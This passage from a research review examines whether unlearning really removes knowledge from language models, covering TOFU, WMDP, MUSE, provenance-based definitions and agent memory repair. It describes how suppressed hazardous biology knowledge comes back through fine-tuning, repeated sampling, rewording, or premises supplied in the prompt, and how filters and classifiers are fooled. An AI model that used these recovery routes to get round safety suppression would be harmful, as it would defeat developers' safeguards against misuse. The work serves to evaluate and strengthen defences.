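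An experiment on a much smaller model shows how easily a recovery test can mislead. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained a network to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, and then to stop reconstructing feature B. In one version, B and another feature, A, pointed in opposite directions along the same axis. The paper measures recovery by how often the network's output was higher for an input with B than for one without, where 50% is chance. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised this from 50.5% to 81.5%. Removing the minus sign from negative values also made the output larger, but the output responded most to inputs without B, and the figure was 15.9%. A test that used only inputs containing B would have counted both interventions as recoveries.

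Results from probing hidden states suggest that unlearning methods are weak, but researchers will not know how weak until they run the same probes on models that never had the knowledge.

### Uncertainty as a test of removal

Some methods hide a fact by teaching the model false alternatives. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, call this obfuscation, and propose to detect it by how uncertain the model is. For a question with options c, the entropy is

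H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The entropy of a model's answer probabilities measures how uncertain it is about a multiple-choice question. With five options, entropy ranges from zero, when the model is certain, to ln 5, or about 1.61, when it gives all five equal probability. Under one definition, a fact is gone when the model is about as uncertain as one trained without that fact. An obfuscated model should be less uncertain, because it has only moved probability from the correct answer to a few wrong ones.

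They tested two methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using pairs of people with Wikipedia pages. WHP+, a refinement of Who's Harry Potter, trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name substituted for theirs. DF-MCQ, their own method, trains the model to give equal probability to every option in multiple-choice questions about the target.

| | Correct answers | Entropy | Refusals on open questions |
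|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.3% | 0.18 | 0% |
| WHP+ | 36.7% | 1.10 | 9.2% |
| DF-MCQ | 18.9% | 1.61 | 92.7% |

With WHP+, the model gave wrong answers to most open questions but still chose the right option on multiple-choice questions far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. Open questions alone would have made WHP+ look better than it was.

DF-MCQ's perfect score is less informative, because the method trains the model to produce the flat distribution that the test measures. On separate yes-or-no questions, the trained model came close to maximum uncertainty but still answered yes to 78% of the true statements and only 58–66% of the false ones. There were only 23 true statements, so the difference may be due to chance.

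Maximum entropy is also the wrong goal if a model could make a reasonable guess without the knowledge. A model that had never read about Wilhelm Wattenbach might still favour German birthplaces because of his name. If it gave the five options 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%, its entropy would be about 1.42. Sun and colleagues' definition would make 1.42 the target, but they had no retrained model to measure it with. A flat output also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the hidden states. Sun and colleagues accept that there is "no clear boundary" between obfuscation and unlearning.

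### Forget and retain questions that depend on each other

Most benchmarks score questions about the knowledge to be forgotten separately from questions about the knowledge to be retained. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, found this design in 82% of the 72 papers from 2024 that they surveyed. This design lets a method succeed by recognizing questions in the first group and refusing to answer them, but only if no question belongs to both groups.

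They tested this on TOFU by joining two questions, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. A model retrained without the first author made up an answer about him and answered correctly about the second. A model trained to prefer refusals refused the whole request. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions and garbles them before they reach the model, failed to detect the combined request, so the model answered both parts correctly. Gradient ascent, usually considered a weaker method, gave the best results on the combined questions, though it had already done more damage before this test.

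In an experiment on WMDP, researchers replaced one wrong option in each of a set of ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget corpus. The original model scored slightly higher with this change, but after RMU, overall accuracy fell by about 28 points, to near the level of guessing. RMU had evidently made the model react to the word regardless of the question's subject.

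A method can also do well on a benchmark with fixed questions by fitting only those questions. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches each TOFU question and answer for the name of a forgotten author and refuses if it finds one. It handled at least 99.7% of the forget questions and all of the retained ones as intended, without removing anything from the model. It doesn't meet TOFU's own standard of resembling a retrained model, but some papers leave that standard out. For WMDP, the testing software puts a line naming the topic before every question. ECO's classifier had learned to check that line for the word "college", which appears in the topics of many retained questions but not in WMDP's. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the line, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 37%.

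In these cases, poor measurement had concealed a weak method. Sometimes, though, the target itself is at fault because some of the facts to be kept depend on facts to be forgotten. RWKU requires a model to forget a celebrity but keep facts about closely related people and things, and assumes that the two don't overlap. None of the methods tested in the original paper did well on both. If a retained answer really depends on a forgotten fact, no method should be able to remove the fact and keep the answer.

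### Five per cent of the forget set

Pal and colleagues repeated RMU's biology unlearning on Zephyr with a random 5% of the forget set. WMDP accuracy fell from 64.7% to 28.0%, compared with 30.5% using the whole set. MMLU accuracy was nearly the same, at 56.7% and 57.5%. More careful ways of choosing the 5% made little difference, and NPO gave similar results. The small sets needed longer training. With 1% of the data, RMU took more than 70 passes to match the result of one pass through the full set.

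The researchers then had a language model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity, and unlearned only those lists of words. This produced most of the effect. When given the opening of a forget-set passage about bacteria in urine samples, an everyday medical subject, the unlearned models continued with gibberish, including the one trained only on keywords.

If the aim is to remove the influence of particular records, the score must be a poor measure, since it hardly changes when the method never sees 95% of them. Triantafillou and colleagues do ask a method to generalise from a few examples when the aim is to remove a whole concept. But a list of keywords contains no findings or procedures, so its success suggests that the method taught the model to react to the vocabulary of biology, which fits the SARS-CoV-2 result.

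Pal and colleagues point to redundancy in the forget set as another explanation. They found that models unlearned with small subsets were about as resistant to adversarial prompts as those unlearned with more of the data. After further training, however, the models that had seen less of the forget set sometimes recovered the knowledge faster, a difference that was not visible in the WMDP score. This happened, for example, when models that had unlearned biology were then trained on maths problems.

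### Scores that reward refusal

Yoon and colleagues audited the measures. Most either compare the model's answer with the correct one, by shared words or similarity of meaning, or record the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Many papers treat a lower score on any of these measures as better.

Suppose the correct answer is "Susan lives in Philadelphia". A model with no information about her might guess "Susan lives in Boston", which has three of the four words in the right order, so its overlap is 0.75. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" has an overlap of zero. The refusal gets the better score even though the guess is what a retrained model might produce. The same thing happened in Sun and colleagues' tests, where WHP+ had an overlap of 21.0 and DF-MCQ had 10.7. They attribute part of the difference to WHP+ repeating words from the question in its wrong answers.

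Yoon and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which such scores favour methods designed to block answers, and better blocking is then mistaken for better unlearning. They object to using these measures without a reference model, not to the measures themselves. They also want papers to test abilities that the forget set may have produced, as well as the answers it contains. Data poisoning is a good example, because the attacker's aim is to change the model's behaviour, not to make it recite the poisoned examples. In one data-poisoning evaluation they cite, existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour even when the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples.

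This is a measurement failure, and changing the definition would not fix it. A developer could adopt the retraining standard in principle and still report only the overlap score.

### What provenance would have caught

A provenance-based definition would have prevented only some of these failures. It specifies which facts a model must lose, but someone still has to measure whether it has lost them. Compressing the model, reading its hidden states, or training it on unrelated data can reveal facts that the definition covers but the unlearning method left in the weights.

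The deep-unlearning experiments have the same weakness, because they count a fact as lost when the model stops giving it. In Susan's case, a model might stop stating any of the three facts in {t0, d, a} and get a perfect Success-DU score while still storing all of them in its weights. A larger set also has more ways to fail, since the return of a single fact is enough to undo the deletion. If each fact independently had a 10% chance of returning after compression, the deletion would survive 73% of the time for the set of three and 66% for the set of four, {t0, d, b, c}.

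Provenance is most useful where forget and retain questions depend on each other. With the polynomials for Susan's case, a benchmark designer could see that her neighbours' cities also depend on a, the location of Elm Court. The designer could then either change the retain questions or require the method to delete b and c instead of a. Provenance could also show when a method removes too much, since facts about urinary infections presumably wouldn't appear in any derivation of a dangerous technique.

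Derivation from retained facts would also explain recovery in some cases. If a model still knows that Susan rents a flat in Elm Court, and further training teaches it where Elm Court is, it can derive her city even if the unlearning method did not fail. The knowledge-graph result may be an example if exact rules connect the facts. But the business answers and WMDP biology that came back cannot be derived from chemistry or school maths.

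### Better tests, and tests of the tests

Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, warned that using it alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", but Thaker and colleagues found several papers that used only WMDP. The TOFU and Who's Harry Potter papers contain similar cautions.

Some researchers have responded by building harder tests. BLUR, a benchmark described in the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), combines forget and retain questions, inserts forbidden terms into harmless questions, and supplies training sets of graded difficulty for relearning tests. These features address the specific problems Thaker and colleagues raised. But BLUR can't cover every way of asking a question, and simple rewording or clues in the answer options can still distort a score.

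Another response is to test the metrics themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) evaluates each metric for faithfulness and robustness. For faithfulness, researchers train some models with the forget set and some without, then calculate how often a randomly chosen model from the first group gets a higher knowledge score than one from the second. For robustness, they check whether a finding of successful unlearning still holds after compression or relearning. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which extends the approach to models that also handle images, combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, so a high score on one can't fully make up for a low score on the other. A metric with 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for robustness gets 0.45.

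*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 metrics using 30 models trained with the forget set, 30 trained without it, and 150 unlearned ones. The paper's own metric, which is based on internal activations, ranked first overall. It would be good for independent researchers to confirm this result.

*OpenUnlearning* rightly calls faithfulness "a minimal criterion". Neither group of models it compares has been through unlearning, so a metric could separate them perfectly and still count suppression as removal. The comparison also needs models that never had the knowledge, which are easy to make for TOFU's invented authors, but for virology someone would have to pre-train a model without it. The same paper recommends compression and relearning as final checks before release but considers them unsuitable for routine scoring. That is sensible for researchers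 comparing many settings, but a paper that claims to have removed hazardous knowledge should surely run the final checks.

### When suppression may be enough

The most direct reply is that developers don't need to remove hazardous knowledge from a model whose weights stay private. Ren and colleagues write that filtering harmful knowledge "may only require output-level suppression". Thaker and colleagues consider filters reasonable when users can reach a model only through the company's interface, and say filters may work better than changing the weights. Yoon and colleagues agree that withholding answers is often enough if the developer claims only to do that.

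Some of the evidence that a model retains knowledge doesn't matter if outsiders can't get the weights. They can't read the hidden states, and the company controls compression, so it can test the version it will run. Relearning is harder to dismiss because some companies let customers fine-tune their models. A thief who copied the weights could use any of these methods.

Keeping the weights private doesn't protect against repeated questions either. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled many answers to each TOFU question and estimated the chance that at least one in 64 would contain the forgotten fact. With SimNPO, the model revealed the fact on 15.6% of questions when asked once and on an estimated 76.4% when asked 64 times. Some of those answers would be lucky guesses that a retrained model would also make, and a user may not know which of 64 answers is right. But the test needed no access to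 the weights, so a company that relies on suppression would have to measure what its model reveals over many attempts, with the filters switched on.

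## Whether a model's knowledge can be listed as facts

Sampling 64 answers to a question still tests only one wording of the question. Provenance should avoid this weakness because it applies to facts regardless of wording, but it requires someone to list the facts and write the rules that connect them. The housing office had both in its database, whereas a developer has only a set of weights and must find out whether they contain anything similar.

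### Extracting a graph from a model

Researchers usually write each fact in a knowledge graph as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Susan, lives in, Philadelphia). Sun and colleagues treat all of a model's knowledge as one such graph. A model's knowledge of a fact can also be partial, so DUMIC gives each triple a calibrated confidence.

Large extraction projects show that a model can fill such a graph. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes GPTKB, a method that asks a model for triples about one subject, then has it pick out the named people and things among the objects. Each of these becomes a new subject, and the process repeats. Starting from the American engineer Vannevar Bush and stopping at a depth of ten steps, GPTKB extracted 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini in 27 hours for $3,500. This was a single run in English, so it can't show how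 much the list would change with another starting point or another way of asking.

*GPTKB v1.5* (2025) reports a later run on GPT-4.1 that cost $14,136 and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects. In a manual check of 100 triples, 75% were correct, 14% were wrong, and the rest couldn't be judged, mostly because parts of them made no sense. A wrong triple isn't necessarily a flaw in a list of what the model knows, since it may accurately record what the model would answer.

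Gaps in the list are more serious. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) found that the GPT-4.1 graph was less than 25% complete for symmetric relations, such as being someone's sibling, where each triple implies its reverse. At least 2% of the subjects were paraphrases of other subjects. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), which has 38.4 million triples, tries to resolve such duplicate names while building the graph.

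A developer can use an incomplete list to find some of the facts that imply a target, but not to justify a claim that nothing left in the model implies it, because any missing triple could help imply the target.

### Facts that a model holds in one direction

Rules are harder to extract from a language model than facts. If a database stores that Alice's husband is Bob, one rule is enough to derive that Bob's wife is Alice. A language model trained only on the first statement usually can't answer a question about the second, a failure known as the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model with a billion parameters answered almost none of the reversed questions correctly after ordinary training, but 50% after training on data designed to fix the problem.

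A model that fails to recall a fact in the reverse direction may well still understand the relation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to word order, because models that saw facts in both orders during training did about equally well in both directions. But training on both orders may only make the model store the fact a second time. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models whose training had overcome this failure, known as the reversal curse. It found little evidence of a single representation that worked in both directions, and its measurements were consistent with a model that stores each direction separately.

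Someone also has to define the reverse of a fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping a fact's two terms doesn't always give a valid statement, since a spaniel is a dog but a dog may be another breed.

When tracing provenance, a developer should list facts as the model stores them but take the inference rules from whoever might question it, because a person can reverse a fact even if the model can't. Suppose the model stores a marriage as a forward entry f and a reverse entry r. Either entry is enough for a person to work out the marriage, so its provenance polynomial is f + r. If the developer deletes only f, any reader can still recover the marriage from r.

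Some knowledge doesn't fit into triples. A graph can list the steps of a laboratory procedure, but it would not capture the ability to see that a cell culture is failing and guess why. The practical tests that developers now use alongside WMDP, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, measure abilities much closer to this kind of troubleshooting than to recalling how two things are related. A graph of triples would therefore leave out much of what worries safety researchers.

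### When two wordings are one fact

Suppose a housing office has "Susan lives in Philadelphia" in its Homes table and "Susan's home is in Philly" in an old mailing list. These are unrelated rows until someone merges them or writes a rule that connects them. The problem is worse for language models, because their training text states the same fact in many ways and nobody merges the different wordings beforehand. There are at least three ways to treat these wordings.

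One option is to put all wordings of a fact into an equivalence class, so that they count as a single fact with a single symbol. The polynomial for Susan's city stays t0 + ab + ac + d, and deleting t0 means deleting every wording of that fact. This is surely what most people want when they ask for a deletion. DUMIC's reference graph does this for names, treating Lily Evans and Lily Potter as one person.

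Similarity of meaning isn't enough for equivalence, though, because it doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Living in Philadelphia is much the same as living in Philly, which is close to living in the Philadelphia area, which is close to living in southeastern Pennsylvania. Every step is small, but the last statement no longer identifies the city. DUMIC's graph also merges "sister of" and "sibling of" when both connect the same two people, and keeps the more specific one. These aren't equivalent either, since a sibling may be a brother.

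Another treatment is to count each wording as a separate witness, with its own symbol and a rule that derives the target from it:

w1 + w2 + w3 + … + ab + ac + d

Listing each statement as its own item handles implications that run only one way, and it fits the evidence that models store a fact and its reverse separately. But the list has no end, and missing one item is enough to leave the knowledge in the model. If a method has a 95% chance of removing each of 20 wordings, independently of the others, it has only a 36% chance of removing them all.

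The last treatment sets a distance threshold. Software turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. Everything within a chosen distance of the target then counts as the target, so nobody has to list every wording or even think of them all. But a short distance doesn't guarantee the same meaning. "Susan works in Philadelphia" is probably close to the target, while her street address and postal code, without the city's name, could be much further away and reveal more.

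When the knowledge is dangerous, separate witnesses seem the best basis for a definition, because each wording only has to be checked for whether it gives the target away. Distance is more useful for finding candidates, which someone then has to judge.

### Where the suppressed probability goes

Deleting one wording from a language model can change its answers to the others. All three treatments assume that it leaves them unchanged, as deleting a row from a database leaves the other rows.

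Suppose a model answers a question about Susan's home with "Susan lives in Philadelphia" 90% of the time, "Her home is in Philadelphia" 6% of the time, and something else 4% of the time. Unlearning then cuts the first answer to 10%, so the other answers' combined share rises from 10% to 90%. If they keep their proportions, each becomes nine times as likely, and the paraphrase rises from 6% to 54%. The model's chance of naming the right city falls only from 96% to 64%.

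Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the squeezing effect in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*. They used NPO to make a small Llama model forget a tenth of TOFU's invented authors. Before unlearning, the model's answer was that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. Afterwards, its answer was "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and its overlap with the new answer was 0.20, so the unlearning had largely worked by the usual measures.

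To find out whether this was typical, they collected many answers from the original model and sorted them into three groups by how likely the model was to give them. Another language model rated how close each answer was in meaning to the target answer, and the most likely answers were the closest. After NPO, the model's answers were only slightly less close than that group, and much closer than those of a model retrained without the data about the authors. Early in training, both NPO and gradient ascent made the most likely alternatives more probable. Gradient ascent later ruined the model, which in one case just repeated the word "always", but with NPO the paraphrases remained likely.

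The effect depends on how the model initially spreads its probability over possible next words. *ReLearn* (2025) describes something similar in Llama 2, which gave several words a good chance of coming next. When NPO suppressed the most likely word, the second most likely took its place. Gemma had put nearly all its probability on one word, and suppressing that word spread the probability over random ones.

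Li and colleagues' remedy is to add the model's own confident answers to the forget set. One version penalises the most likely next words along with the target word, and the other samples whole answers and unlearns them. In provenance terms, the method uses the model to generate a list of witnesses that nobody can write by hand. The list covers only answers to the question asked, so it would miss a reversed question. The improvement was also small. On a combined score for forgetting and general ability, the version that samples whole answers got 0.61 against 0.58 for NPO on the smallest model, and 0.64 against 0.63 on the largest. Retrained models scored 0.64 and 0.65 respectively.

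### Other ways to ask

Changing the form of a question can matter more than changing its words. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tested unlearning methods on facts about 200 famous people. Training the model to answer direct questions with a refusal such as "I don't know" cut the probability of the correct answer by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 5% on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent, which trains on ordinary text, cut that probability by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple-choice questions.

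Ye and colleagues use Stephen King's year of birth to explain the multiple-choice result. Training may teach the model not to write "1947" after his name, but the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter such as "A", which the training did not cover. The comparison is a little unfair, because even a model without the knowledge would put some probability on the right letter. If there were four options and the original model gave the right one a probability of 80%, complete forgetting would lower that to 25%, a relative fall of about 69%, so a fall of 5% is still very poor.

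Their own method edits the weights so that the model treats one person's name as another's, for example answering questions about Stephen King as if they were about Donald Trump. The edit takes seconds and works on differently worded questions because they all contain the name. It is obfuscation by Sun and colleagues' definition, since it adds a false association. Questions that refer to King through his novels, without naming him, would be a harder test.

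*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) draws a wider boundary around the target. If a model must forget that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, it should also fail on four related kinds of question:

- a reworded version of the original question
- the same question with Charles's full name, Charles Philip Arthur George
- the reverse question, who William's father is
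- a question that goes one step further, such as when Charles's son has his birthday

Only the first two are about wording. The reverse question depends on a rule, and the birthday question depends on a second fact, William's date of birth, which the model could reasonably keep. A single score for all of them would not show whether a method had missed a paraphrase or left the model able to derive the answer.

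The team tested 15 methods and found that the models could still produce paraphrased answers. The table gives the probability of the correct answer as a percentage, adjusted for the answer's length. The results are from the 2025 version of the paper, for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that had to forget 5% of TOFU. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer a refusal. PERMU is the paper's own method.

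| | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the authors | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| NPO | 84.4 | 61.5 |
| DPO | 92.2 | 69.3 |
| Task vector | 78.7 | 59.8 |
| PERMU | 39.2 | 30.1 |

These results don't clearly isolate paraphrase as the cause. The older methods had barely worked on the original questions, and every model did worse on the reworded ones. The researchers had adjusted the training so that each method left the model about equally capable, which may have weakened some of the unlearning. Li and colleagues' example is better evidence, because there the original answer had become unlikely and the paraphrase had replaced it.

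PERMU adds random noise to the name in a question so that the model fails to recognise the person. It compares the model's predictions with and without the noise, then trains the model towards the predictions it makes when it can't recognise the name. This makes words that depended on the name less likely. On reworded questions about Harry Potter, PERMU reduced the overlap with the correct answers to 70%, compared with 84% for the best earlier method, so most of the knowledge was still easy to get.

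### Writing questions from a graph

A tester can't try every wording, but can at least make sure that every listed fact gets several questions. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, built a system called LUCID to do this for MUSE, the benchmark based on news articles and books. It works in three stages:

1. One program extracts triples from the forget set and from the retain set.
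2. LUCID drops every triple that appears in both, because an unlearned model is entitled to keep it.
3. A language model writes questions about each remaining triple, using the passage it came from.

The news articles yielded 24,763 facts, of which 16,912 remained after the second stage, and 69,609 questions, or about four per remaining fact. The books yielded 111,855 questions. MUSE's own 100 questions covered only 0.8% of the facts in the news articles and 7.1% of those in the books.

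Jiang and colleagues emphasise that LUCID found hundreds of times as many cases of remaining knowledge as MUSE, but LUCID also used roughly 700 times as many questions about the news, so percentages are more informative than counts. The table shows the percentage of questions about the news articles for which the model's answer matched the correct one in meaning, according to a separate program. The versions of gradient ascent and NPO in the table penalise drift from the original model on retained text.

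| | MUSE's questions | LUCID's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19 | 33.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 31.1 |
| NPO | 6 | 31.0 |
| Task vector | 10 | 34.2 |

Gradient ascent appears to have removed most of the knowledge when the model is tested with MUSE's questions, but hardly any when it is tested with LUCID's. A benchmark of 100 questions can easily miss what a model still knows. The contrast was smaller under a stricter criterion, which required answers to contain every word of the correct one. The share of answers that met it fell from 33% to 18% on MUSE's questions and from 6.7% to 5.3% on LUCID's.

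Removing shared facts also cut the number of news questions by 45% and the number of apparent failures by 58–59%, so the original test had been counting knowledge that models were supposed to keep as a failure to forget. Unlearning methods also have difficulty separating shared facts from unique ones. Jeung and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on DUSK, whose documents deliberately overlap, and found that they either erased shared facts or failed to forget the unique ones.

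Paraphrase is still a problem for LUCID, which detects a shared fact only if the two triples match exactly. If a retained article states the fact with another name or relation, the fact stays in the test. Jiang and colleagues call this matching an approximation, and add that two identical triples can mean different things in different contexts. The extraction is also unreliable. In a manual check, 76% of the triples from the news articles and only 61% of those from the books correctly represented the text. Four questions per fact are better than none, but they cover only a few of the ways to ask about it.

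### Stores that keep facts outside the weights

Most of these difficulties come from having to recover a list of facts from a model's weights. A developer can avoid that by storing the facts separately from the start, as with limited memory language models, which look facts up in a database.

*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* covers 12,228 deletions in 13 databases. For each deletion, the auditors removed the target entry and every entry that matched it under a list of aliases, in effect deleting an equivalence class. The model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases with the lookup switched off. With the lookup on, it still gave the right answer in 0.7% of cases on the model's released database, and in 13.6% on databases where the auditors had added entries with the same answer.

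In one case, the deleted entry said that the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C., but another entry said that the seat of the country's government is Washington, D.C., and the lookup found that one instead. The second entry was a separate fact that supported the same answer, not an alias of the deleted one. Not every correct answer came from a supporting fact like this. In the politics databases, one of the added entries said that Donald Trump was the 45th president. A model could find it after the entry for the 47th was deleted, and answer correctly by accident. The lookup also returned the nearest entry when nothing was similar enough to count as a match, which probably increased the number of correct answers.

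The auditors suggest deleting everything within a set distance of the target, or storing all wordings as pointers to one record, but they tested neither. A large distance might also delete entries that should be kept, such as the one for the country's largest city, New York.

Stores get more complicated when the system itself writes to them. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, may keep a memory between tasks. This memory can contain records of what happened, along with summaries, saved results and procedures that the agent worked out from those records. If a user deletes a preference, a summary may still mention it.

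Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MemoRepair*, deal with this by recording provenance as the memory grows. Whenever the agent uses item u to produce item v, the system adds a link from u to v. When someone deletes or corrects an item, or a software tool changes, MemoRepair does the following:

1. It follows the links from the affected item and withdraws everything it reaches, before attempting any repair.
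2. It works out which of the withdrawn items it could rebuild from what remains.
3. It chooses which ones are worth rebuilding, rebuilds them and tests them.
4. It puts back only those that pass, and only if everything they depend on has passed too.

For the choice in step 3, each item i has a value w_i and a repair cost c_i, and x_i is 1 if the system repairs it and 0 if it doesn't. The system maximises

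Σ (w_i − λc_i) x_i, subject to x_i ≤ x_j whenever i needs j

where λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.3, a summary has value 0.2 and cost 1, and a procedure that needs the summary has value 1 and cost 1. Repairing the summary alone would lose 0.1. Repairing both gains 0.6, so the system repairs both. A single minimum cut solves this exactly. The problem is easier than finding the smallest deletion set because each item needs all of its prerequisites, and the system never has to weigh one way of deriving it against another.

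The system first withdraws every item that used the deleted fact, even if other facts would have been enough to produce it. It then checks whether it can rebuild each item without that fact. This is cautious, and the system doesn't have to record which combinations of sources would have been enough.

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on two collections of agent tasks, ToolBench and MemoryArena. Six existing memory systems left 70–94% of the affected items in use. MemoRepair left none because it is designed to withdraw everything that the links reach, so the more informative results are how much it could restore compared with trying to repair everything.

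| | Restored by MemoRepair (%) | Restored by repairing everything (%) | Cost relative to repairing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 22.4 | 24.6 | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 45.1 | 48.8 | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, tool change | 36.5 | 38.7 | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.1 | 5.5 | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 33.1 | 35.6 | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, tool change | 17.0 | 18.4 | 0.64 |

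Deletion in MemoryArena left little to restore, mostly because the affected items couldn't be made without the deleted one.

The guarantee depends on a complete record, because one missing link can hide everything further down the chain. When the researchers removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use. When they removed 5%, 61.8% did. A graph extracted from a language model is far from complete, since most of its symmetric facts are missing.

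Like OriginBlame's lists, even a complete record shows only lineage. After a user deletes Susan's city, the system could put it back in a rebuilt summary by combining her tenancy with the location of Elm Court.

MemoRepair also handles skills separately from records. It tests a written procedure by running it in isolation. For a skill that the agent has learned by training extra weights, the links identify which training examples to remove, but an ordinary unlearning method has to remove them. In a test on one such skill, withdrawing the affected items stopped the agent from using outdated information but suppressed only 12.5% of the forget set in the weights. An unlearning method alone suppressed 85.7%, but 83.4% of the agent's later actions still relied on outdated items in the store. Using both suppressed 86.4%, and none of the later actions relied on outdated items. Retraining the skill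 without the deleted examples suppressed 91.8% but took 8.4 times as much computation as that unlearning method.

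## Whether a model can work the knowledge out again

An agent that rebuilds a deleted summary from Susan's tenancy and the location of Elm Court is making a deduction. The definition of deep unlearning accounts for such deductions, but only those that follow from a list of rules, R, written in advance. A language model doesn't use that list. Some models fail to combine two facts even though they can recite each one, while others have proved theorems that no mathematician had proved. What can be deduced from a set of facts in practice therefore depends on the ability of whoever, or whatever, is reasoning from them.

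### Tigers and zebras

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, divide a model's knowledge into axioms, which are its smallest units, and theorems, which it builds from them. Their example has six axioms (ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops) and three theorems:

- Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat.
- A cat that is big and striped is a tiger.
- Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

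Suppose a developer doesn't want the model to reason about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model keeps all six axioms, because it needs them for cats and zebras. A user can then describe a big striped cat in the prompt, perhaps under an invented name, and the model can reason about it as before. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". If M is the original model, M_u the unlearned one and x a question about tigers, then

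M(x) ≈ M_u(prompt + x)

Even exact unlearning fails here, because a model retrained without any text about tigers still has the same axioms and responds to the same prompt. Under the retraining standard, no method can do better than that model. The argument applies only when the developer wants to prevent some use of the model. It doesn't extend to data deletion requests, since someone who asked a company to delete their data has little reason to object if another person types it back in.

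The example slightly understates what removal can do. The polynomial for "tiger" is a single product of five axioms (ear, eye, tail, big and striped), so deleting any one of them breaks the derivation. Deleting "tail" would leave the concept of a zebra intact, but the model would lose its concept of a cat. Removing only the concept of a tiger deletes the rule that defines it and leaves every premise in place.

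But a user can supply a missing premise as easily as a missing rule. If C is the information in the prompt, the developer needs

k ∉ Ω((K \ U) ∪ C, R)

If C can be anything, no model that can read will pass, because the user can type in the target itself. A workable definition has to specify what the user might already know. In Susan's case, a user with a map can restore a, so a model that has lost t0, d and a can still name her city.

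Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. They expect filters to have limits too, because the piece of information that completes a derivation may look harmless by itself.

### Models that never saw the documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch without the dangerous documents, which is as close as anyone can get to removing them perfectly. To find these documents, they first had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget corpus. Their filter then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms.

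The strong version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of those for pre-training and 9.36% of those for a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a weaker version instead passed the flagged documents to a classifier trained on expert-labelled examples to separate hazardous from ordinary biology, and discarded 4.96%. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation and did not visibly reduce the models' abilities outside biology.

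The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on the forget corpus for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after pre-training. Further training on Wikipedia articles didn't raise their scores on hazardous biology. Training on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, whereas the others had only suppressed it.

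Filtering did not stop models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with a particular paper's abstract but would struggle to answer without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the model was both trained further and given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can search for the right document could read it without the model's help. That's fair when the abstract contains the answer, but less so when someone needs expertise to combine several papers.

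Some of the test questions could be answered from clues in the options. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of 1,273. They also made a second set of 1,076 questions, for which they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the list of options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second set.

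A model that picks the longest option is inferring the answer from how people write tests, and removing its knowledge of biology won't prevent that. RMU lowered Zephyr's score to 31.2%, well below what someone who knows no biology would get by always choosing the longest answer. A model that had lost only its knowledge of biology should therefore be able to score well above 25% on the full test.

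### Hints scattered over many documents

The strong filter discarded nearly a tenth of all documents, so it must have removed many premises along with the conclusions. A narrower filter would leave more premises in the data, and a model might infer the conclusions from them during training without being prompted to.

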